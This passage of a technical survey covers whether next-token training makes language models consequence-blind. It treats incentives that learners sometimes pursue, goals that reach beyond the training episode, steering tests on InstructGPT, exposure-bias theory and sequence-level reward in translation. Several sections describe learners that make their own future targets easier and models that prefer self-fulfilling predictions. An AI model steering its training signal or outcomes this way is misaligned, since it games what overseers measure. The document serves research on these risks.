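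A comment under the dialogue shows what could happen if developers scored a model's own text by how predictable the model finds it. After "Once upon a time, there was a", the OpenAI model davinci-002 wrote 32 tokens about a little girl who had a special gift, with a total log-probability of −35.3. Repeating "a" 32 times came to about −23.5, which makes that exact string over 100,000 times more probable than the story. Random sampling rarely produces it because there are so many sensible continuations. But a procedure that kept the most probable sequences and trained on them would end up with mostly repetition. Pretraining avoids this because it scores the model against text that people wrote.

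### Incentives that a learner does not respond to

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behavior would raise the score, "revealed" if the training algorithm would learn that behavior given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the trained system actually behaves that way. Under these definitions, teacher forcing on fixed text leaves no incentive to steer. Their experiments study cases where the incentive is present but the designers hope the algorithm won't reveal it.

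In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss on the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the current loss and removes the first number's whole variance from the next one, so it lowers the total loss over the two steps whenever that variance is above 0.25. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, but learners trained on the same loss function with population-based training often did, especially in large populations. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, so learners that had made their own later targets easier were more likely to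 survive.

In a second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step, but constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −½. A policy gradient that counted only the current reward learned to defect, as intended. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, also counted only the current reward, but it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that mostly cooperates has usually just cooperated, so its estimate for cooperation comes mainly from steps where the previous move had already raised the reward.

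An algorithm designed to ignore later rewards may therefore still learn to increase them. The Q-learner also showed far-sighted behavior without far-sighted computation, since it stored only two numbers, one for each action, and had no way to represent a future step.

### From rewarding behavior to rewarding computation

Outcome reward strengthens whatever produced the token. Premise 4 of the original argument is that this was the computation that works out where the token leads, but it doesn't have to be. In the toy model, training can push q to 1 by changing a single bias in the output layer. The rollouts revealed that starting with 0 leads to higher reward, so the trained model only has to store a tendency to start with 0.

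In the dialogue, dxu makes the same point with tic-tac-toe, which a player can play perfectly by following fixed rules, without search. On longer tasks, the number of possible paths grows rapidly, and it becomes simpler to specify the desired outcome than to list rules for every path. Beyond some point, searching for ways to reach an outcome should work better than following rules, unless the search takes too much compute. Neither participant claims to know where that point lies. habryka would have placed it well below the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and was surprised by how far next-token training had brought models toward solving them. Models have since passed that level, but with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show where that point lies for prediction alone.

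Training a model to predict can also produce planning, even without a reward for results. *Next token prediction is a misleading term*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, compares a language model to a spy who has to drive like the locals. The spy can start by copying how often they turn left and right, but real drivers are going somewhere, so a convincing spy needs a map and a plausible route. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is a real example. Its network learned to match the moves favored by a search through 800 positions. The network outputs only the next move, but dxu expects its internal computation to look further ahead. By the same reasoning, dxu argues, a model that could predict a superintelligence's writing would need something like search inside a single forward pass (one run of the network).

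habryka accepts this but thinks that pretraining still leaves something out. People learn from long experience how to manage their own thinking, for instance by restating a problem before they lose track of it. A language model may need such reminders more often than people do, because the start of a long problem can drop out of the text it is able to read. Pretraining teaches it to write them only as often as people do. habryka guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning would correct this. This is a better case for outcome reward than the general claim about lookahead, since the reminder is unlikely under human text and useful to this particular model. But it is a prediction, and a model could learn it as a habit too.

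A commenter on Murphy and Megan's post suggests that reward adds less. In this account, pretrained models already compute features that amount to predictions about later tokens, and reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly finds those features and uses them in whatever way raises the reward fastest. If this is right, comparing a model before and after such training might show much the same internal lookahead, but with more influence after training on which token the model outputs.

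The essay with the spy goes further, claiming that after reinforcement learning "there's no meaningful sense" in which the model is trying to predict a token. This is a fair description of the objective, but an argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* casts doubt on it as a description of the computation. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. Similarly, next-token training can build mechanisms that look nothing like guessing the next token. The post defends predictors, but its reasoning applies equally to reward, because selecting a system for good outcomes doesn't show that it works by considering outcomes.

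### Where the credit stops

Outcome reward credits a token's consequences only up to a time limit. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* defines the "incentivized episode" as the stretch of time over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences. If training runs from January to July, that stretch can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens later affects any update. It is usually far shorter. When a reward arrives at the end of each answer, a token gets credit for its effect on the rest of the answer and on the grader's reaction, but not for what a user does with the answer next week.

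Carlsmith warns against assuming that this stretch matches whatever the developers call an episode. Someone who treated each token of pretraining as its own episode would wrongly conclude that training never adjusts a computation to improve later predictions.

A model may learn goals that extend beyond the training episode. If training rewards collecting gold coins for ten minutes, a model that aims to collect coins for those ten minutes and one that aims to collect them forever can earn the same reward, and training may produce either. A supervisor can also deliberately favor longer-term goals by rewarding actions that seem likely to increase a company's long-term profit. The length of the episode therefore limits how far ahead training directly pressures a model to look, but the trained model may look further.

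### Training on model-written text

The case for consequence-blindness assumes that the model's output has no influence on its training text. The janus post notes that this assumption weakens as more text by language models enters the training data, but leaves open how much that matters.

If an earlier model wrote the text, it is still fixed by the time training starts, so the new model gains nothing by steering it. The new model may still learn to steer by imitation, for example from a model that learned to do so through outcome reward. If developers repeatedly train a model on its own output, its present tokens can affect its future loss. Gradient descent within one round doesn't optimize for that effect, but selection across rounds could, as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Carlsmith mentions one form of selection that is hard to avoid, in which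 researchers try many training methods and keep the ones that work best, but expects its effect to be weak compared with gradient descent.

Correlation causes a stranger problem when a model predicts text written by a copy of itself. Whatever the model is inclined to output is probably also what the copy wrote, so many different predictions could each be right. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for a related situation. The tester tells the model that people will try to carry out whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A tendency to name simple experiments would suggest that the model favors predictions that make the future easier to predict.

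### The steering test

Murphy and Megan wanted to know whether fine-tuning on whole completions makes a model steer its own later text. In their prompts, the model has to choose at random between two answers labeled A and B. One is abusive and full of false claims, and the other is harmless, such as "Hi, I am here to help". The letters themselves are neutral, so Murphy and Megan reasoned that a model that avoids the abusive answer's letter must be anticipating the text that comes with it.

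The experimenters measured the log-odds between the two letters as the next token, averaged over 1,088 prompts, for four sizes of GPT-3 and the four matching InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The base models showed almost no preference. Three of the four InstructGPT models clearly favored the harmless answer, but the fourth, Curie, did not. On another 1,122 control prompts, where both answers were abusive or both were harmless, all four stayed close to even. The prompts recombine about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates, so the experimenters advise treating the error bars as somewhat too narrow.

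They also withdrew their original interpretation. Both answers are already in the prompt, so a model could learn to avoid a letter next to abusive words without anticipating anything.

The experiment also did not compare next-token training with reinforcement learning. In late November 2022, after the experiment, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained most of these InstructGPT models on human-written examples and on model samples that human raters had scored 7 out of 7, which is next-token training on selected text. How it trained the smallest model, Ada, remained unclear. As with the filtered answers in the A/B example, the selection alone could explain the shift in the first token, so the steering provides little evidence about the policy gradient.

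A commenter raised a more general objection. Suppose a base model's prompt introduces a dialogue with an AI assistant that never says anything offensive. A good predictor will avoid the letter that leads to abuse, because the abuse would contradict the description. Murphy answered that the test is informative only without such a prompt. But fine-tuning can have the same effect by teaching the model that the text it continues comes from a polite assistant.

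The planned follow-up has the same weakness. It compares prompts where a single letter would be a complete answer with prompts that imply the model will go on to repeat the chosen text. Stronger steering on the second kind, which the experimenters would count as evidence of non-myopia, would count against the explanation from nearby words. But it would not show whether the model is choosing the later text or only anticipating it, since a model that only predicts a polite assistant should also steer harder when it expects the abusive text to follow.

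Their ideas for later work include a more direct test for base models. In their example, the word "this" precedes ordinary English 9,999 times in the training data and once precedes a junk string followed by a long run of the letter "a". After "this", a consequence-blind model should give the junk string a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A model that was trying to make its own text predictable would choose the string far more often. Choosing it lowers the text's log-probability by 9.2, but if each ordinary word would lower it by about 3, the predictable run of "a" would make up for that within four tokens.

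*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes giving language models the prisoner's dilemma described above, either by explaining the goal in a prompt or by fine-tuning on a reward that counts only the current step. It favors fine-tuning because results from prompts could depend heavily on the wording. A model that cooperates might only be imitating the cooperative people in its training text. One suggestion in the comments is to run the test in an invented language, different enough from the training text that simple imitation wouldn't carry over.

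## Theory and measurement of compounding errors

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on true prefixes and having it generate from its own. It could do more damage as a text gets longer, because each mistake becomes part of the prefix for later tokens. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish the claim that a model continues its own text less well than real text from the claim that this loss of quality grows along the text. The second claim has motivated many alternatives to next-token training, including some that reward whole sequences, and critics have used it to argue that next-token training has a fundamental limit.

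### A 1% error rate over 200 tokens

The best-known argument that errors compound is a short calculation, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token is wrong with probability e, all n tokens are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.01 and n = 200, this probability is about 0.13.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors at different tokens are independent. Suppose instead that a model gets 10% of the tokens wrong in one text out of ten and makes no errors in the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of its texts are entirely right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* raises this objection for transformers in particular, because they attend to everything they have already written, and cites cases where the error rate falls partway through a sequence. It also argues that if errors compounded uniformly, taking the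 most common answer from several samples wouldn't help. That argument is weaker, because if 13% of the samples are right and the rest give many different wrong answers, the right answer can still be the most common one.

The calculation also treats every error as permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by comparing the output with a reference text, using a distance that can't shrink as the two texts get longer. If a solution contains "17 + 25 = 43" and corrects this to 42 two lines later, the correction can't reduce the solution's distance from the reference.

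It is also unclear what counts as a wrong token when a text can continue in several ways. In the earlier "She works as" example, even a model with exactly the right probabilities for the three professions would match a randomly chosen real continuation only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. The calculation is more reasonable for a task like copying a 200-digit number, where every digit has one right value and later digits can't repair an earlier one.

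### Quadratic growth in imitation learning

Researchers studied this problem in imitation learning, where a system learns to act like an expert from recordings, before it became a topic in language modeling. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) connects the two fields by treating the prefix as the situation and the next token as the action, as in the soft Bellman equation. Behavior cloning, the simplest method of imitation learning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in situations the expert encountered. In language modeling, behavior cloning with the usual logarithmic loss is the same as teacher forcing.

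Suppose every training string repeats a single symbol, as in 0000… or 1111…, and a model learns to copy the previous symbol but slips 1% of the time. On true prefixes it makes an average of 2 mistakes in 200 symbols. When it builds on its own output, one slip turns 0000 into 00001, and every later symbol is then wrong until another slip reverses the first. The expected number of mistakes in T symbols with slip rate ε is

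T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

which comes to about 76 for T = 200 and ε = 0.01. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote this formula from an example by Kääriäinen. While slips are rare, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of mistakes.

An earlier general theorem by Ross and Bagnell shows that if a learner errs at a rate of ε in the expert's situations, and the loss at each step is at most 1, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound is quadratic in T because an error can happen at any step and can spoil all the steps after it. Kääriäinen's example shows that this quadratic growth can occur.

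### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues reduce this growth with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. They train a learner on the expert's recordings. Then they let the learner act, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what to do in each. They add these answers to the data, retrain on everything and repeat.

In the string example, copying the first symbol and copying the previous one give the same prediction on every training string, so teacher forcing can't distinguish the two rules. Their predictions differ only after a slip, so an expert who sees 00001 and writes 0 shows the learner which rule is right. A learner that then copies the first symbol no longer repeats the wrong symbol after a slip.

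DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with about uTε. Here ε is the lowest average error rate that any single learner in the class could reach on all the situations collected during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when even the expert can't recover from a mistake, and the guarantee is then no better than T²ε.

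In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer on a track the kart could fall off. More laps of human driving didn't improve behavior cloning, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a Mario trained by behavior cloning often stayed stuck when it ended up right against one. DAgger's data included those positions, and Mario learned to get out of them.

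Their third task, reading handwritten words one letter at a time, is closer to language. Accuracy was 82% when the program read each letter separately, 83.6% when it also learned from the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. Compounding did much less harm here than in the games, since most of the input was the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes couldn't change.

DAgger needs an expert who can respond to the learner's own output. For ordinary text, people would have to continue whatever the model had written. On-policy distillation is similar but uses a teacher model instead of people.

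### When length need not matter

For a long time, the quadratic bound seemed to show that behavior cloning needs much more data for longer tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that it often doesn't. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and training minimizes the logarithmic loss over a set Π of possible models that includes the expert. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

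J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J is the average total reward, R is the largest total reward possible, |Π| is the number of models in the set, and n is the number of complete recordings. The length T doesn't appear in the bound. For example, if R is 1, the logarithm is 1,000 and there are 100,000 recordings, the learner's average reward is within 0.08 of the expert's, whether each recording has 50 steps or 5,000. Similar bounds hold for infinite sets of models, with a different measure of their size.

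The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a text. This probability is the same whichever of them is writing, because they write the same prefix until they first disagree. A learner that rarely disagrees with the expert anywhere in the expert's texts will therefore rarely disagree with the expert in its own. A text that contains any disagreement loses at most R in reward, however long it is.

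This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose theorem takes the error rate per step as given. A learner with independent errors on 1% of tokens would disagree with the expert in 87% of 200-token texts. Its chance of agreeing with the expert on every token of five such texts is about 4 in 100,000, so even a little data would be strong evidence against it. Longer texts make small error rates easier to detect, so a training procedure that can find a better model will reduce the error rate as texts get longer.

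The length T can still matter through R or the size of Π. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R can be as large as T. If each position has its own parameters, the logarithm of |Π| grows with T.

| How the bound grows with length T | Total reward at most 1 | Reward of up to 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every position | no growth | T |
| Separate parameters for each position | T | T² |

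A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, and scoring a finished answer 1 or 0 keeps R at 1, so language models can be in the most favorable cell. However, people don't always continue a text in the same way. For experts who vary their choices, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound. In the worst case it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the gap takes four times as many texts. The bound still doesn't grow with length if total reward is capped at 1. With rewards at every step, the required number of texts can grow with T², even for algorithms that can query the expert during training. It grows only with T if no single action changes the expected remaining reward by more than a fixed amount.

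When positions share parameters, DAgger's data needs therefore don't generally grow more slowly with sequence length than behavior cloning's, but DAgger can help for other reasons. In a two-step example by Foster and colleagues, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but any bad first action is easy to correct at the second step. Behavior cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger only has to learn the correction.

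For their experiments, Foster and colleagues trained imitators with the same architecture as the expert and scaled the rewards so that length alone couldn't increase the total. They varied the length from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider. As length increased, the gap between imitator and expert stayed about the same for the walker, shrank slightly for Beamrider, and grew slightly in a simple driving game.

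The gap grew more clearly in the one language task, in which a small GPT-2-style transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues explain that longer bracket strings require a more complex expert, so the set of models has to grow too. They show that the expert's weights get larger with length. This is consistent with the theorem but only indirect evidence for their explanation, because weight size is a rough measure of complexity.

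### When no available model matches the data

The condition that Π includes the expert is doubtful when a model learns from internet text, or when a small model learns from a much larger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without this condition.

Suppose next-token training must select one of two models of texts that are 1,000 tokens long. Model A is perfect except on a rare kind of text that makes up 1 in 1,000, where it gives every token half the probability it should. Model B is perfect except that it gives the correct first token of every text a probability of 0.55 instead of 1. A makes errors in at most 0.1% of the texts it generates, and B in 45%. But A's extra loss averages 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 2 = 0.69 per text, compared with −ln 0.55 = 0.60 for B, so training selects B. If the texts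 were 100 tokens long, A's extra loss would be 0.07, and training would select A.

Minimizing the logarithmic loss can therefore select a much worse generator than the best one available. Rohatgi and colleagues measure how much worse with the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole texts, which is 0 when they are identical. With plenty of data, the learned model's distance from the expert is at most C times that of the best model in the set, where C is called the approximation factor. For the logarithmic loss, C can grow in proportion to the text length T, and it can be infinite if nothing limits how far a model may underestimate a token's probability. Mixing some of the expert's probabilities into the loss keeps C finite, but C can still grow with length.

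Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that for any method that sums a separate loss for each token, there is a case where C grows at least in proportion to T, even with unlimited data. In their construction, each position has its own parameters, and the best model's distance from the data is only 2^−T. The error this result guarantees is therefore tiny in absolute terms, and they say a stronger construction would be of interest.

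A statistical method called the ρ-estimator keeps C below a constant at any length. It compares models by the probabilities they give to whole texts, using a function that levels off, so one badly predicted text can't outweigh many good ones. In the two-model example, it would favor A. It uses the same fixed texts as next-token training, so in principle avoiding this kind of compounding doesn't require rollouts or rewards. But it has to search for the model that does best against its strongest competitor, which is impractical for large networks.

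No fast algorithm is likely to do as well in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for simple models in which only the last layer learns, assuming that parities are hard to learn with noise. In that problem, the learner sees strings of bits labeled by whether a hidden subset of the bits has an odd sum, and some of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the difficulty of this problem. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep C constant, or even limit its growth to a power of log T. The result does not rule out a factor such as √T. When there are only two possible tokens, learning in blocks of K tokens lowers the factor to about T/K, but the computation required grows very quickly with K.

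The hardness proof applies to learners that receive only samples of text. It does not apply if they also receive the expert's probabilities, as they can in distillation. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether more flexible interaction with the expert could overcome the hardness.

### Attempts to measure exposure bias

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, had small models complete news sentences from prefixes of different lengths. Quality fell as the prefixes got longer, and fell more for prefixes that weren't in the training data. They took this as evidence of exposure bias. But people had written both kinds of prefix, so the difference mostly shows how well a model generalizes to new text, as He and colleagues argue.

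He and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it write 20 more words after either a real prefix or one the model had written itself. Switching to real prefixes improved standard scores for quality and diversity by about 1% at most, and the improvement didn't grow meaningfully between prefixes of 20 and 60 words. Results were similar at 80 and 100 words. Shuffling the words of a real prefix did more harm, lowering one quality score by 6–10%, but the harm faded as the model kept writing, which they call self-recovery.

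These scores can miss a continuation that is well written but unrelated to its prefix. In a second test, He and colleagues therefore treated a large model as the source of real text and trained a smaller one on its output, so they could calculate the correct next-word probabilities after any prefix. The smaller model's error was only about 1–3% larger on its own prefixes than on real ones, again with no upward trend, but almost 90% larger on shuffled ones. Human raters also saw little difference in quality between continuations of 60-word prefixes, scoring them 3.61 out of 5 when the prefix was real text and 3.59 when the model had written it.

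Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They had it continue 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens to a total length of up to 512, and compared its probabilities with those of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, which stood in for the true distribution. GPT-2's total error on its own prefixes was 39% higher with ordinary sampling, and 61% higher when it always took the most probable token, than it would have been if GPT-2 were as accurate there as on real prefixes. This excess grew roughly in proportion to length, which Arora and colleagues describe as near-quadratic growth in total error. Perplexity, the standard measure of next-token accuracy, hardly reflected the excess, because perplexity is calculated on real prefixes.

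The 61% excess is much larger than the effect that He and colleagues found, but far below the T² bound, which would allow over 40,000% at these lengths. It also doesn't isolate the effect of training. Some of it comes from always picking the most probable token, which can produce repetitive text even from a model with perfect probabilities.

The two studies also differ in ways that could explain much of the gap between their results. Arora and colleagues used longer texts and a measure of error with no upper limit, so a few very bad predictions can dominate the total. The model they used as a stand-in for the truth was fine-tuned on articles, so it may also be unreliable after strange machine-written prefixes. The second test by He and colleagues avoids that problem, but it used short texts and small models.

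More recent measurements mostly come from specialized models. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable drop in quality when a model that cleans up speech recordings builds on its own output. The drop is larger for systems that predict several tokens at each step, since they are more likely to get at least one wrong. A later refinement step recovers much of the lost quality.

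*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a small image-and-text model with its teacher on responses of more than 100 tokens. The student's accumulated error is larger on its own prefixes than on true ones, and the gap widens with length. This doesn't establish compounding, because a constant extra error per token would also widen the gap in the running total. *DistillLens* (2026) avoids this problem by using a version of the excess-error measure from Arora and colleagues, which compares the total with what a constant error rate would produce. It also takes the student's teacher as the standard, so the probabilities the student should match are known. These results may not carry over to large models, because small students may be unable to represent their teachers, and Rohatgi and colleagues expect errors to grow with length in that case.

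### Recovery without lookahead

A model can avoid compounding errors without looking ahead. He and colleagues point out that a model that draws each word without using the prefix has no exposure bias, although it writes nonsense. In the string example, copying the first symbol instead of the previous one stops errors from spreading, and neither rule uses later symbols. In the more realistic case of Super Mario, the expert was a planning program that could simulate the exact consequences of its actions, but the learner was a set of four linear classifiers, one for each button, whose inputs were the current screen and a short history. DAgger trained them to get Mario unstuck by copying the planner's choices, although they could not simulate what would happen next.

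Conversely, a model might work out the end of a sentence before writing its first word and still be unable to continue sensibly after an unlucky token. Tests of recovery change the prefix and measure how well the model continues, whereas tests of anticipation can leave the prefix correct. A model may also fail to learn the right predictions even on true prefixes, which is a different problem from exposure bias. Training on rollouts may make a model's long answers more reliable simply by teaching it to handle its own mistakes, so the improvement alone is not evidence of planning.

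## Sequence-level reward in translation and text generation

Around 2015, researchers began to train neural networks for translation, summarization and image captioning on scores for whole sequences. They objected that training on next-token likelihood never exposed a network to its own mistakes, which is the exposure bias problem, and that likelihood didn't measure the quality of the finished text. For translation, they usually measured quality with BLEU, which counts how many of the output's words, and runs of two to four words, also appear in a human translation. BLEU penalizes output that is too short, and scores range from 0 to 100.

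The two complaints have separate remedies, because a network can learn from its own output without any reward. Comparing the remedies gives some idea of how much the reward adds.

### Scheduled sampling

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) changes only the prefixes that the network reads during training. At each prediction, the network reads the true previous word with probability ε, and otherwise reads a word it has just generated. The probability ε starts near 1 and falls during training. The target is always the next word of the real text, and the network is not rewarded or penalized for how a generated word affects later predictions.

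Scheduled sampling raised the BLEU score of an image captioning network from 28.8 to 30.6 and helped its developers win a major captioning competition in 2015. Part of the gain came from noise, since the score still rose to 29.2 when random vocabulary words replaced the network's own. A network that always read its own words during training scored only 11.2, which Bengio and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of learning the task that way.

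Another flaw of scheduled sampling is that its training targets come from the real sentence by position, even when the network's own words no longer line up with it. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2015) gives the example of a real sentence "I took a long walk" and a network that has written "I took a walk". The fifth real word is "walk", so training pushes the network to write "walk" twice. DAgger avoids this because an expert supplies what should follow the learner's own output, but scheduled sampling has no such expert.

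Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proves that the flaw remains even with unlimited data. Suppose the real texts are AA and BB, in equal numbers. If the network always reads its own first letter, the second letter of the real text is A half the time, whichever letter the network reads. Its best prediction is then 50/50, so half of its texts are AB or BA. With ε = 0.5, the best probability of repeating the first letter is 0.75, so a quarter of its texts are wrong. Teacher forcing on the same data would produce a network that writes only AA and BB.

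Statisticians call such a training objective inconsistent. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposes a rival method, accepts the criticism but acknowledges that scheduled sampling improves results on some tasks. Huszár guesses that scheduled sampling did well in the captioning competition because training stopped before the model reached the flawed optimum.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues wanted to train the network on both its own output and the final score. They used REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, but could not get it to work from a randomly initialized network. With about 10,000 possible words at each step, random sentences almost never receive a useful reward.

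MIXER starts with likelihood training and gradually introduces sequence-level reward, beginning with the last words of each sentence. For translation, the network first makes 25 passes over the data with ordinary next-token training. For the next five passes, it still learns most of each sentence this way but generates the last three words itself. REINFORCE then adjusts the probabilities of those three words using the BLEU score of the complete sentence. Every five passes, the network generates three more words itself, until it generates the whole sentence and no longer trains on likelihood. REINFORCE uses as its baseline a prediction of the reward, which a small linear model makes from the network's internal state.

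MIXER was tested on translating German subtitles of TED talks into English, captioning photographs, and writing a headline from the first sentence of a news story. For headlines, the reward was ROUGE-2, the share of the real headline's two-word sequences that also appear in the network's version. The scores below are for greedy generation, in which the network always writes its most probable next word.

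| Task and measure | Likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

In translation, scheduled sampling improved the score by 2.4 points without any reward, compared with MIXER's 3.0. It lowered scores in the headline task, so the reward probably accounts for more of MIXER's gain there. But some of that gain was specific to the measure. The network trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.8 on BLEU, lower than the likelihood-trained network's 8.2, while one trained on BLEU scored 9.3. ROUGE-2 doesn't penalize extra words, which may explain part of the difference.

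Greedy generation can miss good sentences that begin with a less probable word. Beam search reduces this problem by extending several partial sentences in parallel and keeping the most probable ones. It is a limited form of lookahead added outside the network. In two of the three tasks, MIXER with greedy generation did better than any of the other methods with beam search, and it ran about ten times as fast as a search over ten partial sentences. MIXER also improved with beam search, but its lead shrank. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) gives approximate translation scores, read from the MIXER paper's graph, of up to 20.3 for likelihood training and up to 21.9 for MIXER, both with beam search. The gap is about 1.6 points, compared with 3.0 for greedy generation.

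Reward training and search therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit, though the network may have learned habits of word choice rather than how to look ahead.

### Minimum risk training and the actor-critic method

Developers of older statistical translation systems had long used minimum risk training when *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) adapted it to neural networks. For each source sentence, the method samples up to 100 translations from the network, adds the human one, and scores them all. Training then shifts probability from the worse candidates to the better ones. In the paper's example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5, where lower is better. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected loss, or risk, of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the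 risk to −0.83.

When applied to a network already trained on likelihood, this method added between 5 and 7 BLEU points on five Chinese–English test sets, but only about 1.5 points for English–French and English–German. Shen and colleagues suggest that Chinese–English gained more because the languages are less alike and each sentence had four human translations to compare with. Two people compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred the new version in just over half of cases and the old one in just under a quarter.

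The actor-critic method of Bahdanau and colleagues gives a translation model separate feedback on each word. A second network, the critic, estimates the score the finished sentence will get if the model writes a given word next and then continues in its usual way. It makes this estimate for every word in the vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the words with high estimates. The critic therefore computes a kind of lookahead, but it takes the correct translation as input and is used only during training. The translation model only has to learn which words received high estimates.

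Actor-critic training raised BLEU on the TED talks from 19.3 to 21.7 with greedy generation and from 21.5 to 22.5 with beam search. On a much larger English–French dataset, combining the critic's signal with some likelihood training raised BLEU by 1.5 points with greedy generation and 0.4 with beam search. Bahdanau and colleagues found that networks trained on their own output often improved on new sentences while doing worse on the training sentences, so part of the benefit came from less overfitting. To rule out overfitting as a factor, they trained networks to correct misspelled text, for which they could generate unlimited examples. The actor-critic method still reduced the error rate from 40.9% to 37.0% on 30-character strings with half the characters corrupted.

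### The dispute over sharpening

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the reward caused such gains. They first trained a German–English network with likelihood. Training it further with REINFORCE on a BLEU-based reward raised its score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated this second stage with a reward of 1 for every word, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

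A constant reward contains no information about quality, so training with it amounts to next-token training on the network's own unselected output. It can still sharpen the network's distribution, giving more probability to words that are already probable. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.9. When the network samples it, the update raises the word's logit by 0.1 times the step size. When the network samples anything else, the update lowers that logit by 0.9 times the step size. These changes cancel on average, but nine updates out of ten raise the logit. A translation network rarely samples from the same prefix more than a few times, so the larger downward correction may never happen.

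Choshen and colleagues also simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of about 30,000, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation network. The best word received a reward of 2, the ten words that were most probable at the start received 1 each, and the rest received nothing. Within 100,000 updates, the best word rose to first place only if it had started in second. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly increased even after a million updates. In their real network, when the correct word was not the first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that reward training mostly adjusts choices that a network already has nearly right.

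*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) repeated the comparison in two settings. In the first, the network had already learned from the TED talks used for reward training. In the second, it had learned from a different collection of texts, so it had more left to learn. The BLEU scores below are for beam search that keeps five partial sentences at a time.

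| Training after the first stage | Familiar texts | New kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| Constant reward | 34.1 | 20.4 |
| BLEU reward | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.4 | 24.5 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.7 | 27.1 |
| Likelihood on human translations | not tested | 29.4 |

The constant reward didn't help in either setting. On the new texts it made translations worse at the usual learning rate and added only 0.09 points at a tenth of that rate. It also sharpened the distribution more than the BLEU reward did, so sharpening can't explain the gains on new texts. Subtracting the running average helped a lot, because it gave poor translations negative rewards and the network could learn to avoid them.

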